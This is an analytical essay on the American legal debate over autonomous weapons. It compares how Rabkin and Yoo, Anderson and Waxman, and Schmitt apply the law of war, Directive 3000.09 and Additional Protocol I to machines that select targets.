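# John Yoo and the US Legal Defense of Autonomous Weapons: A Comparison with Anderson, Waxman and Schmitt

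## The dispute over autonomous weapons and the law behind it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments, human rights groups and lawyers have argued since 2012 over whether a treaty should prohibit such weapons. Five American legal scholars have written at length against prohibition. John Yoo, a Berkeley law professor who served in the Justice Department under George W. Bush, writes with Jeremy Rabkin, a law professor at George Mason University. Kenneth Anderson of American University and Matthew Waxman of Columbia also write together. Michael Schmitt chaired the International Law Department of the US Naval War College when he published his two articles on the subject, one with Jeffrey Thurnher, an army lieutenant colonel.

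All five oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, and they disagree mostly about the law of war, the rules on how armed forces may fight. Anderson, Waxman and Schmitt hold that the existing rules can govern these weapons as they govern rifles and missiles. Rabkin and Yoo defend the weapons and also want some of the rules loosened. The size of that difference depends on what the rules require and on a treaty that the United States signed in 1977 but never ratified.

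### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. It covers any weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". It includes "human-supervised" systems, where an operator watches and can break off an attack but does not have to approve it. It excludes "semi-autonomous" weapons, for which a human has already picked the target or the specific group of targets. The standard example is a fire-and-forget missile, which homes in on an aircraft that the pilot chose.

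Landmines are an awkward case because they too kill with no operator present. The directive excludes them. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, also exclude them by reading the verb "select" narrowly. On their reading, pressure or movement triggers a mine, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses among possible targets by some kind of computation. They also warn against relying too heavily on the category, since automation comes in degrees and little separates "highly automated" from "autonomous".

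By the Pentagon's definition, autonomous weapons were not new in 2012. The Phalanx system on warships can detect incoming missiles by features such as speed and altitude and fire on them automatically. Heller (2023) counts it as an autonomous weapon that has long been used for defense. The American Patriot system on land and Aegis system at sea defend against missiles that arrive with little warning, and Israel's Iron Dome shoots down rockets. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) classed Patriot, Aegis and Iron Dome as human-supervised autonomous systems.

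In the same article, though, Schmitt wrote that no such weapons had "even left the drawing board". The two statements are consistent only if the second refers to *fully* autonomous weapons, which operate without a supervisor. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) concede that the only substantive difference between supervised and fully autonomous weapons is that a person with override power carefully monitors the supervised ones. Campaigners for a ban drew roughly the same line. They opposed weapons with no human input, or with so little supervision that it amounts to none, and excluded what they called automatic defence systems. The dispute is therefore largely about weapons that did not exist when it began, although the official definition also covers weapons that had been in service for years.

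Remotely piloted drones such as the Predator are not autonomous in the sense used here, because a distant human operator fires their weapons. Directive 3000.09 preserves this distinction by prohibiting an uncrewed aircraft with semi-autonomous weapons from choosing its own targets if it loses its communications link. Popular writing often ignores the difference. Rabkin and Yoo (2017) open *Striking Power* by observing that Presidents Bush and Obama ordered "robots to kill individuals with precision-guided missiles". Those robots were drones, and people chose their targets. The drone campaigns therefore did not test a machine's ability to tell a soldier from a civilian, whatever they showed about precision.

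### Two documents in November 2012

The public debate began with two publications released two days apart. On 19 November Human Rights Watch (2012) released *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report produced with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, and urged governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively. *Losing Humanity* argued that such weapons could not follow the rules that protect civilians, would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from firing, and would leave nobody properly accountable for the harm they did.

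The ban was to cover development and production as well as use. A treaty against use alone would let states keep improving sensors and software and testing how well they perform. Defenders of autonomous weapons rest much of their case on what that work might produce, and a treaty against development would end it.

On 21 November 2012, Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch, in its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), called it the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive does not ban any class of weapon outright. It mainly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when a weapon uses force, but its glossary does not define "appropriate".

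Its practical force lies in the approval process. Three kinds of use go through the Pentagon's ordinary channels:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- human-supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they do not select people as targets;
- non-lethal measures against equipment, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

Anything else needs the consent of two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. In an urgent military need the Deputy Secretary can waive most of these requirements. The legal review is the exception. (The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text; as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, it keeps the definition but drops the word "human" before "operator".)

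Anderson and Waxman compare the two documents to ships passing in the night. Pentagon officials were writing rules for technology then under development, while Human Rights Watch was making long-run predictions, so they focused on different risks. Diplomats soon took up the issue. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in April 2013, and 117 states agreed that November to hold a meeting of experts on the subject in May 2014 under the UN's Convention on Conventional Weapons.

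### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

International lawyers distinguish the law on when states may use force from the law of war, which governs how they fight. Under the UN Charter, a state may attack another only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Once fighting starts, the law of war applies equally to both sides, even if one began the war illegally. A soldier in an illegal invasion does not violate it by shooting at enemy troops, but a soldier defending against that invasion does violate it by shooting prisoners. Most writing on autonomous weapons stays within the law of war. Rabkin and Yoo also consider when states should use force, for instance to stop a humanitarian disaster.

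The law of war distinguishes weapons law, which covers whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, from targeting law, which covers whether a particular use of it is unlawful. Schmitt's examples are a rifle, which is a lawful weapon even though shooting a civilian with it is a crime, and biological weapons, which are unlawful even against enemy troops. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War were inaccurate but not unlawful in themselves, because Iraq could lawfully have aimed them at troops in open desert or at very large military installations. Their use was illegal because Iraq launched them towards cities, where they could not reliably hit any military target. Schmitt's main complaint against *Losing Humanity* is that it conflates weapons law and targeting law.

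Anderson and Waxman list three ways a weapon can fail the weapons-law test. It may be indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military target. It may cause combatants suffering that serves no military purpose, as a shell filled with glass shards that X-rays cannot detect would. Or its effects may be uncontrollable, like those of a contagious disease. Few weapons are illegal on these grounds, because lawyers judge a weapon by the uses its designers intended rather than by the worst thing someone could do with it.

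Most of the legal limits on autonomous weapons come from targeting law, and its first principle is distinction. Attackers may target combatants and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. Some doubt always exists in combat, so this rule applies only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. How much distinction requires of a machine is still disputed. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle and define the weapons too broadly.

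An attack on a lawful target must still be proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. There is no fixed formula for weighing the two, and the judgment depends on the state of the war. In Schmitt's example, an attack on a command post that will probably kill five civilians brings a greater military advantage early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat. The test depends on what the attacker reasonably expected, so an attacker who reasonably expected five civilian deaths and caused fifteen has complied if five would not have been excessive.

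Attackers must also take feasible precautions. They have to verify the target, warn civilians where circumstances allow, and choose the less harmful of two ways to get the same result. If cutting transmission lines would disrupt enemy command as effectively as bombing electrical substations, with less danger to civilians, they must cut the lines.

A state is supposed to work through much of this in a weapons review before a new weapon reaches its forces. Its lawyers examine whether the weapon is lawful at all and what limits the law places on its use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires such reviews. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary review before formal development and another before fielding.

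### Additional Protocol I and customary law

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, wrote down most of these targeting rules in their modern form. The United States helped negotiate it and signed it that December. A Defense Department study that year found that the treaty's only significant military problem was its ban on reprisals, which are otherwise illegal attacks made to force an enemy to stop its own illegal attacks.

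Ten years later, President Reagan declined to submit the Protocol to the Senate. In his letter of 29 January 1987 (Reagan Library 1987), he called it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed", mainly because it automatically treated "wars of national liberation" as international conflicts and gave combatant status to irregular fighters who did not distinguish themselves from civilians. Pentagon officials objected that the first provision made a fighter's rights depend on the justice of the cause. Hans-Peter Gasser, senior legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, replied that the Protocol neither recognised terrorist groups nor legitimised their acts.

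Reagan gave the military's objections to the Protocol a single sentence, but declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive (2023) show how extensive they were. In May 1985 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that they wanted 23 reservations or understandings on 27 articles, and concluded that a text with so many would be useless as a code. Nuclear weapons were a large part of the worry, but an earlier Joint Staff paper had also criticized Article 52, which limits attacks to military objectives. The Joint Staff argued that destroying infrastructure or industry that contributed only remotely to the fighting could still "significantly curtail the enemy's will to continue hostilities". This is close to what Rabkin and Yoo call coercion, meaning force intended to make an opponent's leaders concede rather than to destroy their army. Their discontent with the Protocol's targeting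 rules therefore has a history inside the US government that is unrelated to robots.

The United States remained bound by some of the treaty's rules after refusing to join it, because customary law can bind a state that never joined a treaty on the same subject. Customary law forms when states follow a practice consistently and regard it as legally required. Reagan's letter proposed to keep the Protocol's "positive provisions" as customary law. At a 1987 workshop that the Red Cross held with American University's law school, Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, supported the Protocol's protection of civilians from terror attacks, its bar on clearly disproportionate civilian casualties and its duty to take practicable precautions. He rejected its ban on reprisals and its special protection for dams, dikes and nuclear power stations.

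Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that most of the Protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities reflect customary law. On that view, distinction and proportionality bind American forces even if the Senate never approves the Protocol. But Schmitt notes that while the US accepts the Protocol's definition of a military objective as custom, a US Navy handbook extends it to objects that sustain a war effort, such as oil exports. An American lawyer can therefore accept the core rules and still dispute which factories and power plants they protect, a question the Protocol's text does not settle.

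### The main works, 2012–2017

- 2012: Anderson and Waxman, *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, a short policy essay that predates the campaign for a ban.
- February 2013: Schmitt, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a direct reply to Human Rights Watch.
- April 2013: Anderson and Waxman (2013), *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, with the subtitle *Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can*.
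- May 2013: Schmitt and Thurnher, *Out of the Loop*, which expands Schmitt's February article.
- 2014: Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict*; Reisner formerly headed the Israeli military's international law department.
- July 2017: Anderson and Waxman, *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a handbook chapter that they drafted mostly in 2015.
- September 2017: Rabkin and Yoo, *Striking Power*, which also covers cyber and space weapons.

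## Anderson, Waxman and Schmitt: existing law can govern these weapons

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson and Waxman begin their case for keeping the present law of war by predicting that militaries will make weapons autonomous gradually, one function at a time, to match faster weapons and protect their own troops. In one of their examples, a small armed robot scouts ahead of infantry in a town. At first the robot looks for the signatures of enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. In a later version, the robot starts the attack and the soldier can only veto it. Later still, it fires on its own unless it estimates that civilian harm will exceed a set level.

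Designers have two reasons to make weapons more autonomous. An enemy can jam or hack the link between a robot and its operator, and as machines get faster, a remote operator may react too slowly to be of use. Even so, Anderson and Waxman expected genuine autonomy to remain rare for the foreseeable future and to appear mainly where reaction speed matters most.

If they are right, there is no obvious point at which a weapon under human control becomes autonomous, which is one of their reasons for opposing a ban treaty. This also shapes their legal analysis, because a military lawyer learns little from the label "autonomous" and has to find out how well a particular system performs in a particular place.

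### The same weapon under the sea and in a city

Autonomy alone does not make a weapon fail either of the main tests in weapons law. Anderson and Waxman argue that an autonomous weapon is not indiscriminate by nature if it can get reliable enough information to find a lawful target. The ban on needless suffering concerns what a weapon does to the combatants it hits, and a bullet causes the same wound whether a soldier or a computer chose the target.

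Each use must then satisfy distinction and proportionality, and whether it does depends heavily on the setting. A system that can recognise a submarine or an incoming missile but cannot tell a fighter from a shopkeeper could be lawful under the sea and unlawful in urban infantry fighting. Under the sea, its targets are machines and there are few civilians, if any. Distinction mostly requires recognising the right object, and proportionality is easy to judge because there is so little civilian harm to weigh. In urban infantry fighting, the targets are people, some of them fighters hiding among civilians, and many shots require a judgment about how much civilian harm the target is worth.

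Anderson and Waxman think it is a mistake to begin with urban combat, where a lawful autonomous weapon would be hardest to design and may be impossible. That is a fair answer to the claim that all such weapons are illegal. It is less reassuring about what states will do, since nothing in the technology limits these weapons to easier settings such as undersea combat.

They do consider how engineers might handle fighting among civilians. For distinction, a programmer could start with a list of plainly lawful targets, such as people firing at the robot, and have the machine generalise from there. Proportionality requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit ("apples and oranges", in the essay's words), so someone must give the machine values for different targets and different kinds of people. Someone must also set the level of confidence required before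 it fires. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman judged that engineers were far from managing this among civilians, "even in basic conceptualizing".

Anderson and Waxman's interim answer is to avoid the calculation. Early systems could follow a hard rule, such as not firing, or referring the decision to an operator, if they detect any human within a set radius of the target. The machine then does not have to determine whether the person is a civilian or what the target is worth. Such a rule would forbid many attacks that the law permits, and they rely on that margin to make the weapon clearly lawful. But the rule protects only people whom the sensors detect, and it is useless for a weapon whose targets are people.

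### Schmitt and Thurnher: people make the judgment earlier

Schmitt reaches a similar conclusion through a more strictly legal argument. Replying to Human Rights Watch, he argues that even a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians can be lawful if commanders use it where there are no civilians, for instance against tanks in remote desert or from warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. The weapon would need a built-in limit on where it can go. Schmitt and Thurnher add that it arguably needs a time limit as well, because few places stay free of civilians permanently.

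The argument also works against some weapons. Lawyers judge a weapon by its intended use, so an anti-personnel system designed for cities that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants is unlawful in itself. Schmitt draws a further consequence. If Human Rights Watch were right that none of these weapons could ever comply, customary law would already prohibit them, with or without a treaty. (A treaty could still add something, since the proposed ban extended to development.)

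But most battlefields contain civilians, and the rules there require judgments that Schmitt and Thurnher did not expect machines to make for the foreseeable future. Their solution is to have people decide earlier what counts as too much risk: when they program the system, when they adjust its settings before launch, and above all when a commander orders it into a particular area. The machine only checks its sensor readings against those settings. Schmitt and Thurnher compare the settings to rules of engagement, the orders, often stricter than the law, that tell troops when they may fire.

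They apply this first to doubt about a target. Programmers could attach values to what the sensors detect: a small body would suggest a child and lower the likelihood that the person is a combatant, while firing a weapon would raise it. The system would hold fire once doubt passed a set threshold. That threshold should match what a reasonable human attacker would do with the same information, and could allow more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet district. A machine also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait for someone to shoot at it before it responds. Schmitt and Thurnher admit that measuring doubt this way will be "highly challenging".

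Estimates of collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and their property, are easier to automate. Attacking forces already use a standard procedure to calculate the expected number of civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that civilians are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher see no reason why a machine could not do this calculation. The estimate determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, and that officer still has to decide whether the attack is proportionate by weighing the harm against the military advantage.

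Schmitt and Thurnher propose that people set limits in advance on how many civilian deaths a system may cause for a given military advantage. Programmers might allow a maximum of one civilian death for an enemy tank, which Schmitt and Thurnher think would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. The system could raise the limit if it found a concentration of tanks, or a tank moving towards the front. In February 2013 Schmitt argued that operators must be able to adjust such limits. The joint article, published in May, also accepts a fixed limit if it is very conservative. If the war changes so that destroying a tank no longer justifies any civilian death, the commander must not use the system with the fixed limit.

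Preset limits have an obvious weakness, and Schmitt and Thurnher recognize much of it. Proportionality concerns a particular attack, whereas a preset limit reflects somebody's earlier guess about attacks of that kind. The longer a weapon operates after its last human adjustment, the more likely it is that the facts have changed. For instance, a system might rely on a study of when residents come and go, and the residents might since have changed their habits. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that the decision to use the weapon generally becomes less reasonable as that interval grows. This legal constraint weighs most heavily on weapons that search for targets for long periods out of contact, although the ability to do so is one of the main benefits of autonomy.

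Schmitt regards another rule, the duty to choose the less harmful weapon, as the key to the controversy. If a human-controlled weapon would cause less civilian harm, with no loss in the chance of success and no significant risk to its operator, the law forbids using the autonomous one. Schmitt also uses this reasoning to argue against a ban, because when the autonomous weapon would be less harmful, a ban would let the attacker lawfully use the more harmful one.

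The effect of the qualification about risk to the operator depends on which weapon the commander would otherwise use. Almost any uncrewed weapon reduces that risk compared with a crewed aircraft, so a commander could often justify an autonomous weapon that harms more civilians. An autonomous weapon has no such advantage over a remotely piloted drone, so the commander would have to point to something else, such as speed or resistance to jamming.

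### Doctrine and policy

Schmitt's central claim is about existing law. It would hold even if the technology fell far short of expectations, though commanders could then lawfully use it in fewer places. Anderson and Waxman offer advice to the US government, and their argument depends more on forecasts. They predict that other states will build these weapons whatever the United States does, and that machines may eventually avoid killing civilians whom soldiers would have killed.

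Anderson and Waxman write that a completely autonomous weapon would itself have to address proportionality as well as distinction, while Schmitt and Thurnher put those duties on the people who program and launch it. The difference is small in practice, because an engineer who sets a no-fire radius has already made the proportionality judgment for the weapon.

Anderson and Waxman differ more from Schmitt in how they treat morality. They debate it directly, while he deals with it mainly through the Martens Clause, a treaty provision dating from 1899. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause keeps people protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch wanted weapons reviews to apply it. Schmitt answers that the clause only fills gaps, and that treaties and custom now leave very few. On this reading, even widespread public revulsion at killer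 robots is unlikely to make them illegal.

### Four objections to autonomy itself

Some objections apply to any autonomous weapon, however well its makers regulate it. Anderson and Waxman answer four of them, with uneven success.

Anderson and Waxman treat the claim that machines will never be able to comply with the law as a forecast that nobody has grounds to make, since research on autonomous decision-making was then only a couple of decades old. They write that it is "quite possible" that fully autonomous weapons will never meet the standard, even far into the future, but argue that human soldiers often fall short of it too, through fear, panic and vengeance.

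Schmitt gives two examples of human error. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, believing that it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots made a close visual pass of two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. These cases show that having a person in the loop does not guarantee the right decision, but they do not show that a machine would have made it. The Vincennes computers had the altitude right, but this does not mean they could have recognised a civilian flight. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that autonomous weapons could never comply with the law, but leaves open how likely they are to do so.

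Anderson and Waxman reject the argument that a human must make the decision to kill, though they concede that it rests on a principle "that one either accepts or does not accept". They argue that consistently behaving as the law requires matters more morally than whether the "package" is a human or a machine. They expect attitudes to change as people entrust their lives to driverless cars and surgical robots.

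The analogy is weak because a weapon is meant to kill its target and a car is not meant to kill anyone, so a person could consistently welcome the car and oppose the weapon. Predicting that people will stop objecting also gives them no reason to stop. Anderson and Waxman make a stronger argument when they ask where forbidden autonomy begins. If a machine finds the target, recommends the attack and gives a soldier two seconds to veto it, it is hard to say that the soldier made the decision in any sense relevant to the principle.

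Schmitt and Thurnher reject the objection that nobody will be responsible for a machine's war crimes, because a human always decides how to program the system and when to launch it. Anyone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is responsible for them. An operator is also responsible for sending a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants into an area where the two mix. Commanders are liable if they ordered the attack, knew it was coming and failed to stop it, or learned of it later and took no action against those responsible. Designers are liable only if they built the system specifically to commit a war crime.

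All of these people knew, or should have known, what was going on. The list does not cover a malfunction that a careful operator could not have foreseen. Anderson and Waxman accept that gap because they think focusing on individual prosecution is a mistake. A trial comes after the harm, while the state or armed group fighting the war can prevent harm through its planning, rules of engagement and legal reviews. They believe the law protects people best when it applies to a side as a whole. They also worry that insisting on a human defendant would block machines that might save lives. They do see one gain for individual accountability, which is that computer code records value judgments that would otherwise exist only in someone's mind.

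This is a good account of how armies come to obey the law, but it does not fully close the accountability gap. A state is responsible for breaches of the law, and under the law of war the legality of an attack depends on what was reasonable at the time. If nobody could have foreseen the malfunction, there may have been no breach, and then the state is not responsible either. The state also writes the rules of engagement and reviews its own weapons, so accountability depends a good deal on whether anyone outside can make it follow those rules and conduct those reviews properly.

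**War will become too easy.** If robots keep soldiers out of danger and precise weapons harm fewer civilians, leaders may resort to force more often. Anderson and Waxman find this objection morally backwards, because it would keep people in danger as hostages to restrain their leaders. They add that the same reasoning would count against high-altitude bombing and any other technology that reduces risk. They also argue that the objection assumes there is a right amount of force, although states sometimes need force to stop aggression or atrocities. Rabkin and Yoo develop this last point much further.

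The hostage argument is strong against withholding a safer weapon in a war already under way. It does not answer the concern about total deaths, since several wars fought with safer weapons could kill more people than one fought without them. Anderson and Waxman reply that politics, diplomacy and the nature of threats affect how often wars happen far more than the choice of weapons does. They may well be right, but they offer no evidence.

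### "Autonomous and unlawful is easy"

Anderson and Waxman are not confident that the weapons will turn out well. They write that "autonomous and unlawful is easy", while a lawful system for the most difficult settings is hard. They imagine a state such as Russia or China selling a weapon for use in cities that shoots at whatever is firing and ignores bystanders. The United States would consider such a weapon illegal and would not field it, but American troops might have to face it. The need to respond quickly could then create demand for more autonomous defences.

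They also list less dramatic dangers. Autonomous systems might interact in ways nobody predicted. An operator might supervise a weapon in theory but lack the time or information to overrule it, so a system that its users believe to be supervised would in effect be autonomous. These warnings limit the essay's defense to the claim that careful states can build and use lawful weapons. Anderson and Waxman expect less careful states to find unlawful weapons cheaper and quicker to make, which is why they consider shared norms important.

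### Mops, rifles and the human benchmark

By 2025 parts of the argument about capability had changed. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* reports that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, and that some existing platforms recognise gestures of surrender such as raised hands. Critics had objected that a machine cannot read intentions, but the article argues that it does not have to, because the law protects a fighter who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender. Wounded fighters are a harder problem, but the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so a pilot strafing a trench does not have to notice what an infantryman standing in it would see.

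Civil wars are even harder, since fighters and civilians may dress alike and carry the same guns. The article says that in these wars a machine should often hold fire until someone takes a direct part in the fighting. It concedes that a machine may miss a lookout, or a person directing mortar fire by phone, and suggests that a cautious program would treat such people as civilians.

Its most provocative example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. The target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision bomb would kill everyone inside. An autonomous drone would kill the soldiers but also an expected three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article concludes that the attacker must use the drone because it is the less harmful of two lawful means.

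The article argues that only people carry out attacks in the legal sense. This is its answer to the objection that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone picks the cleaner out and shoots. In the article's view, the drone executes a process, and the human who launched it aimed at the command centre, just as a human with a bomb would have done.

This argument is persuasive for a single building that is itself a lawful target. It would not apply to a drone searching a whole neighbourhood for fighters, where no single military objective could justify each mistake. Even in the single-building example, the operator could presumably set the drone to fire only at people in uniform, since it recognises uniforms with high reliability and weapons with only medium reliability. That would spare the cleaner, and the duty to take precautions would seem to require it.

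The other exchange of 2025 concerned whether anyone should compare machines with soldiers at all. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller replies to criticism from Schwarz and Renic in one article and from Bo in another. Heller argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it shows that the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers would. Heller thinks machines may pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but that in dense cities this may take decades or never happen.

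Schwarz and Renic doubt that the comparison is productive, and expect poor data to make the weapons brittle and biased. Bo points out that human error in targeting has no clear benchmarks, and that an accuracy rate measured on one sample may not hold in the next war. Heller answers that soldiers' training has the same defect, and a worse one, because no exercise can reproduce the fear of death. Heller adds that most of the law's categories depend on visible behaviour, such as wearing a uniform or raising a white flag, rather than on mental states. There are exceptions that need human judgment, such as Heller's case of two boys playing with toy guns.

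Heller's argument is stronger in principle. If a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, it is hard to justify sending the soldiers. But Bo's point about benchmarks affects how the rule would work, because a state cannot show that its weapon matches its soldiers unless it knows how often they make mistakes. Heller cites psychological studies, shooting-accuracy figures and statistics on misidentified targets from Afghanistan and Iraq, but the rule would require a comparison for each combat situation.

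Heller's test is also stricter than Schmitt's in one respect. Schmitt would let a commander use the more harmful machine when the alternative puts an operator at significant risk. Under Heller's test, if soldiers would comply better with the law, the state must send them or forgo the attack, whatever the risk to them.

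## Rabkin and Yoo: new weapons should loosen the law

Anderson, Waxman and Schmitt ask whether autonomous weapons can follow the law of war. Rabkin and Yoo think the weapons can, and then ask whether the law still reduces death and destruction, which they consider its purpose. If a robot can black out a city without killing anyone nearby, a rule that protects the power station but leaves a barracks full of soldiers open to attack may lead to more deaths. Chapter 5 of *Striking Power* (2017) argues for this conclusion from the much less controversial claim that precise weapons do less harm.

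### From precision to less harm

The chapter begins with remotely piloted drones. A Reaper drone can follow a suspected commander for weeks, giving its crew time to become surer who the person is and to strike when no civilians are near. Better information and aim allow a smaller warhead. The crew can also change the plan if a family walks into view, whereas nobody can call back a bomb that has left the aircraft. Because a drone carries no pilot, commanders can accept losing it.

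Rabkin and Yoo use Kosovo to show why that last point matters. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days until its president, Slobodan Milosevic, withdrew from Kosovo. NATO estimated about 500 civilian deaths. Critics complained that NATO made its bombing less accurate by keeping its planes above 15,000 feet to avoid Serbian air defences. Rabkin and Yoo answer that NATO could have flown drones lower to confirm targets visually, and accepted the loss of some drones. That is plausible, but they do not estimate how many of the 500 deaths it would have prevented.

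Rabkin and Yoo read the law of war as requiring armies to use the least destructive means available, and they end their discussion of piloted drones by concluding that robots "may even be morally required". They are more careful about autonomous weapons, saying that "we should choose the robot" if programmers can get its errors and collateral damage below those of a human fighter. Heller's later test is similar, but it also requires the state to show first that its weapon passes.

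### Drones have pilots

Rabkin and Yoo's evidence for precision comes mostly from the drone campaigns. They cite estimates that American strikes in Pakistan between 2006 and 2015 killed 2,789 fighters from the Taliban, al-Qaeda and allied groups and 158 civilians, so civilians were about 5 per cent of the dead. Later in the chapter they give outside groups' estimates that strikes in the Middle East and East Africa killed over 3,000 suspected militants and over a thousand civilians, or roughly one civilian in every four deaths. Both sets of figures could be right, since they cover different places, but the second supports the case for drones much less strongly. *Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives* (Rabkin and Yoo 2017), an essay adapted from the chapter, includes only the Pakistan figures.

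Neither set is much evidence about autonomous weapons. A drone strike depends on a missile, a camera, and people who watch the screen and decide whether to fire. Rabkin and Yoo contrast drones with missiles by pointing to "the real-time decision-making of human pilots", which an autonomous weapon lacks. Autonomous weapons would also be used under different conditions. Rabkin and Yoo expect states to want autonomy especially where an enemy can cut a weapon's link to its operator, and an enemy who can do that is unlikely to let a Reaper circle overhead for weeks.

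Rabkin and Yoo's evidence about machines that decide alone is thinner. They note that Google's self-driving cars had covered more than half a million miles without an accident, while Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, with 32,000 deaths. But that is one death per 94 million miles, so an ordinary driver would also be expected to cover half a million miles without a death. They need to compare the cars with human drivers on lesser accidents, but they give no human figure for these. The systems that could recognise uniforms and raised hands by 2025 are better evidence, because they concern what a targeting machine can perceive.

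Precision also doesn't correct a mistake about what the target is. In 1994, American pilots misidentified two US Army helicopters over Iraq and shot both down. Rabkin and Yoo acknowledge part of this when they write that precise munitions reduce the risk to civilians only in combination with long-range drones and "high-quality intelligence". If analysts pick the wrong house from an old map, a more accurate missile is more likely to destroy that house. A drone crew might notice children's bicycles outside, but an autonomous weapon would detect them only if somebody had designed it to.

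### Cheaper force as a benefit

Rabkin and Yoo mostly agree with the earlier defenders on the standard objections to autonomy. They see no reason why a human must pull every trigger, and think it matters more that a killing has legitimate grounds. They would hold commanders responsible for the "foreseeable decisions of their robots" and suggest that liability could extend to programmers and designers. They may be stricter on designers than Schmitt and Thurnher, but they still leave a gap in liability for unforeseeable malfunctions.

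Rabkin and Yoo define robots more broadly than the others do. They describe landmines, which Anderson and Waxman exclude, as "just primitive versions of robotic warfare" and as proof that states already use weapons that fire without a human decision. They are right that states use such weapons, but mines are an awkward precedent for an argument about precision because a mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it.

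The first real break comes over the objection that robots will make war too easy. Anderson and Waxman reply that the choice of weapons has little effect on how often wars happen. Rabkin and Yoo accept that cheaper force may mean more of it, and they welcome this, because states may then use force "more often to promote desirable ends". They have two main uses in mind:

- **Preventive strikes.** Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian nuclear facility in 2007. Israel and the United States might decide against a similar attack on Iran for fear of losing pilots and killing civilians. Drones would remove the first worry and, they argue, reduce the second.
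- **Humanitarian intervention.** A state that stops a massacre pays the whole cost and gains almost nothing material from it, so states intervene too rarely. Rabkin and Yoo imagine drones attacking Hutu government troops during the Rwandan genocide.

They also accuse critics of confusing the law on starting wars with the law on fighting them, since the weapons used in a war do not determine whether the war itself is legal. This is right as a statement of law, but the critics are also predicting how often leaders will choose war, and Rabkin and Yoo largely share that prediction.

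Rabkin and Yoo need to show that the additional good wars would outweigh the additional bad ones, and they don't attempt it. Drones make force easier to use for invaders as well as rescuers, and they name Russia and China among the countries that will have them. The Rwandan example has a further difficulty, because protecting people from killers who live among them may require controlling territory, and Rabkin and Yoo concede early in the book that air attacks cannot do that.

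Preventive strikes would also strain the law on starting wars. In a passage quoted in Perez's (2019) review essay, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bots*, Rabkin and Yoo write that American drone strikes fit the UN Charter only if self-defence covers attacks that may not be imminent. Otherwise, they say, the United States and its allies must admit to waging preventive war.

### Coercion and civilian infrastructure

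Their largest departure concerns the purpose of force. In the book's opening chapter, *We Must Think Anew*, they describe the goal of war as coercing the enemy. On this view, states often fight because each misjudges the other's strength or resolve. A limited attack corrects the misjudgment, and having more small steps between a diplomatic protest and an invasion gives both governments more chances to stop. Political scientists call this a rationalist account of war, a term Yoo uses in the subtitle of his article *Embracing the Machines*.

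Robots fit this theory less well than Rabkin and Yoo suggest. An attack demonstrates resolve if a bluffing government would not have launched it. A robot's great attraction is that it puts none of the attacker's people at risk, so sending one shows less resolve than sending a pilot. A robot attack can still demonstrate capability, and the attacker still risks retaliation.

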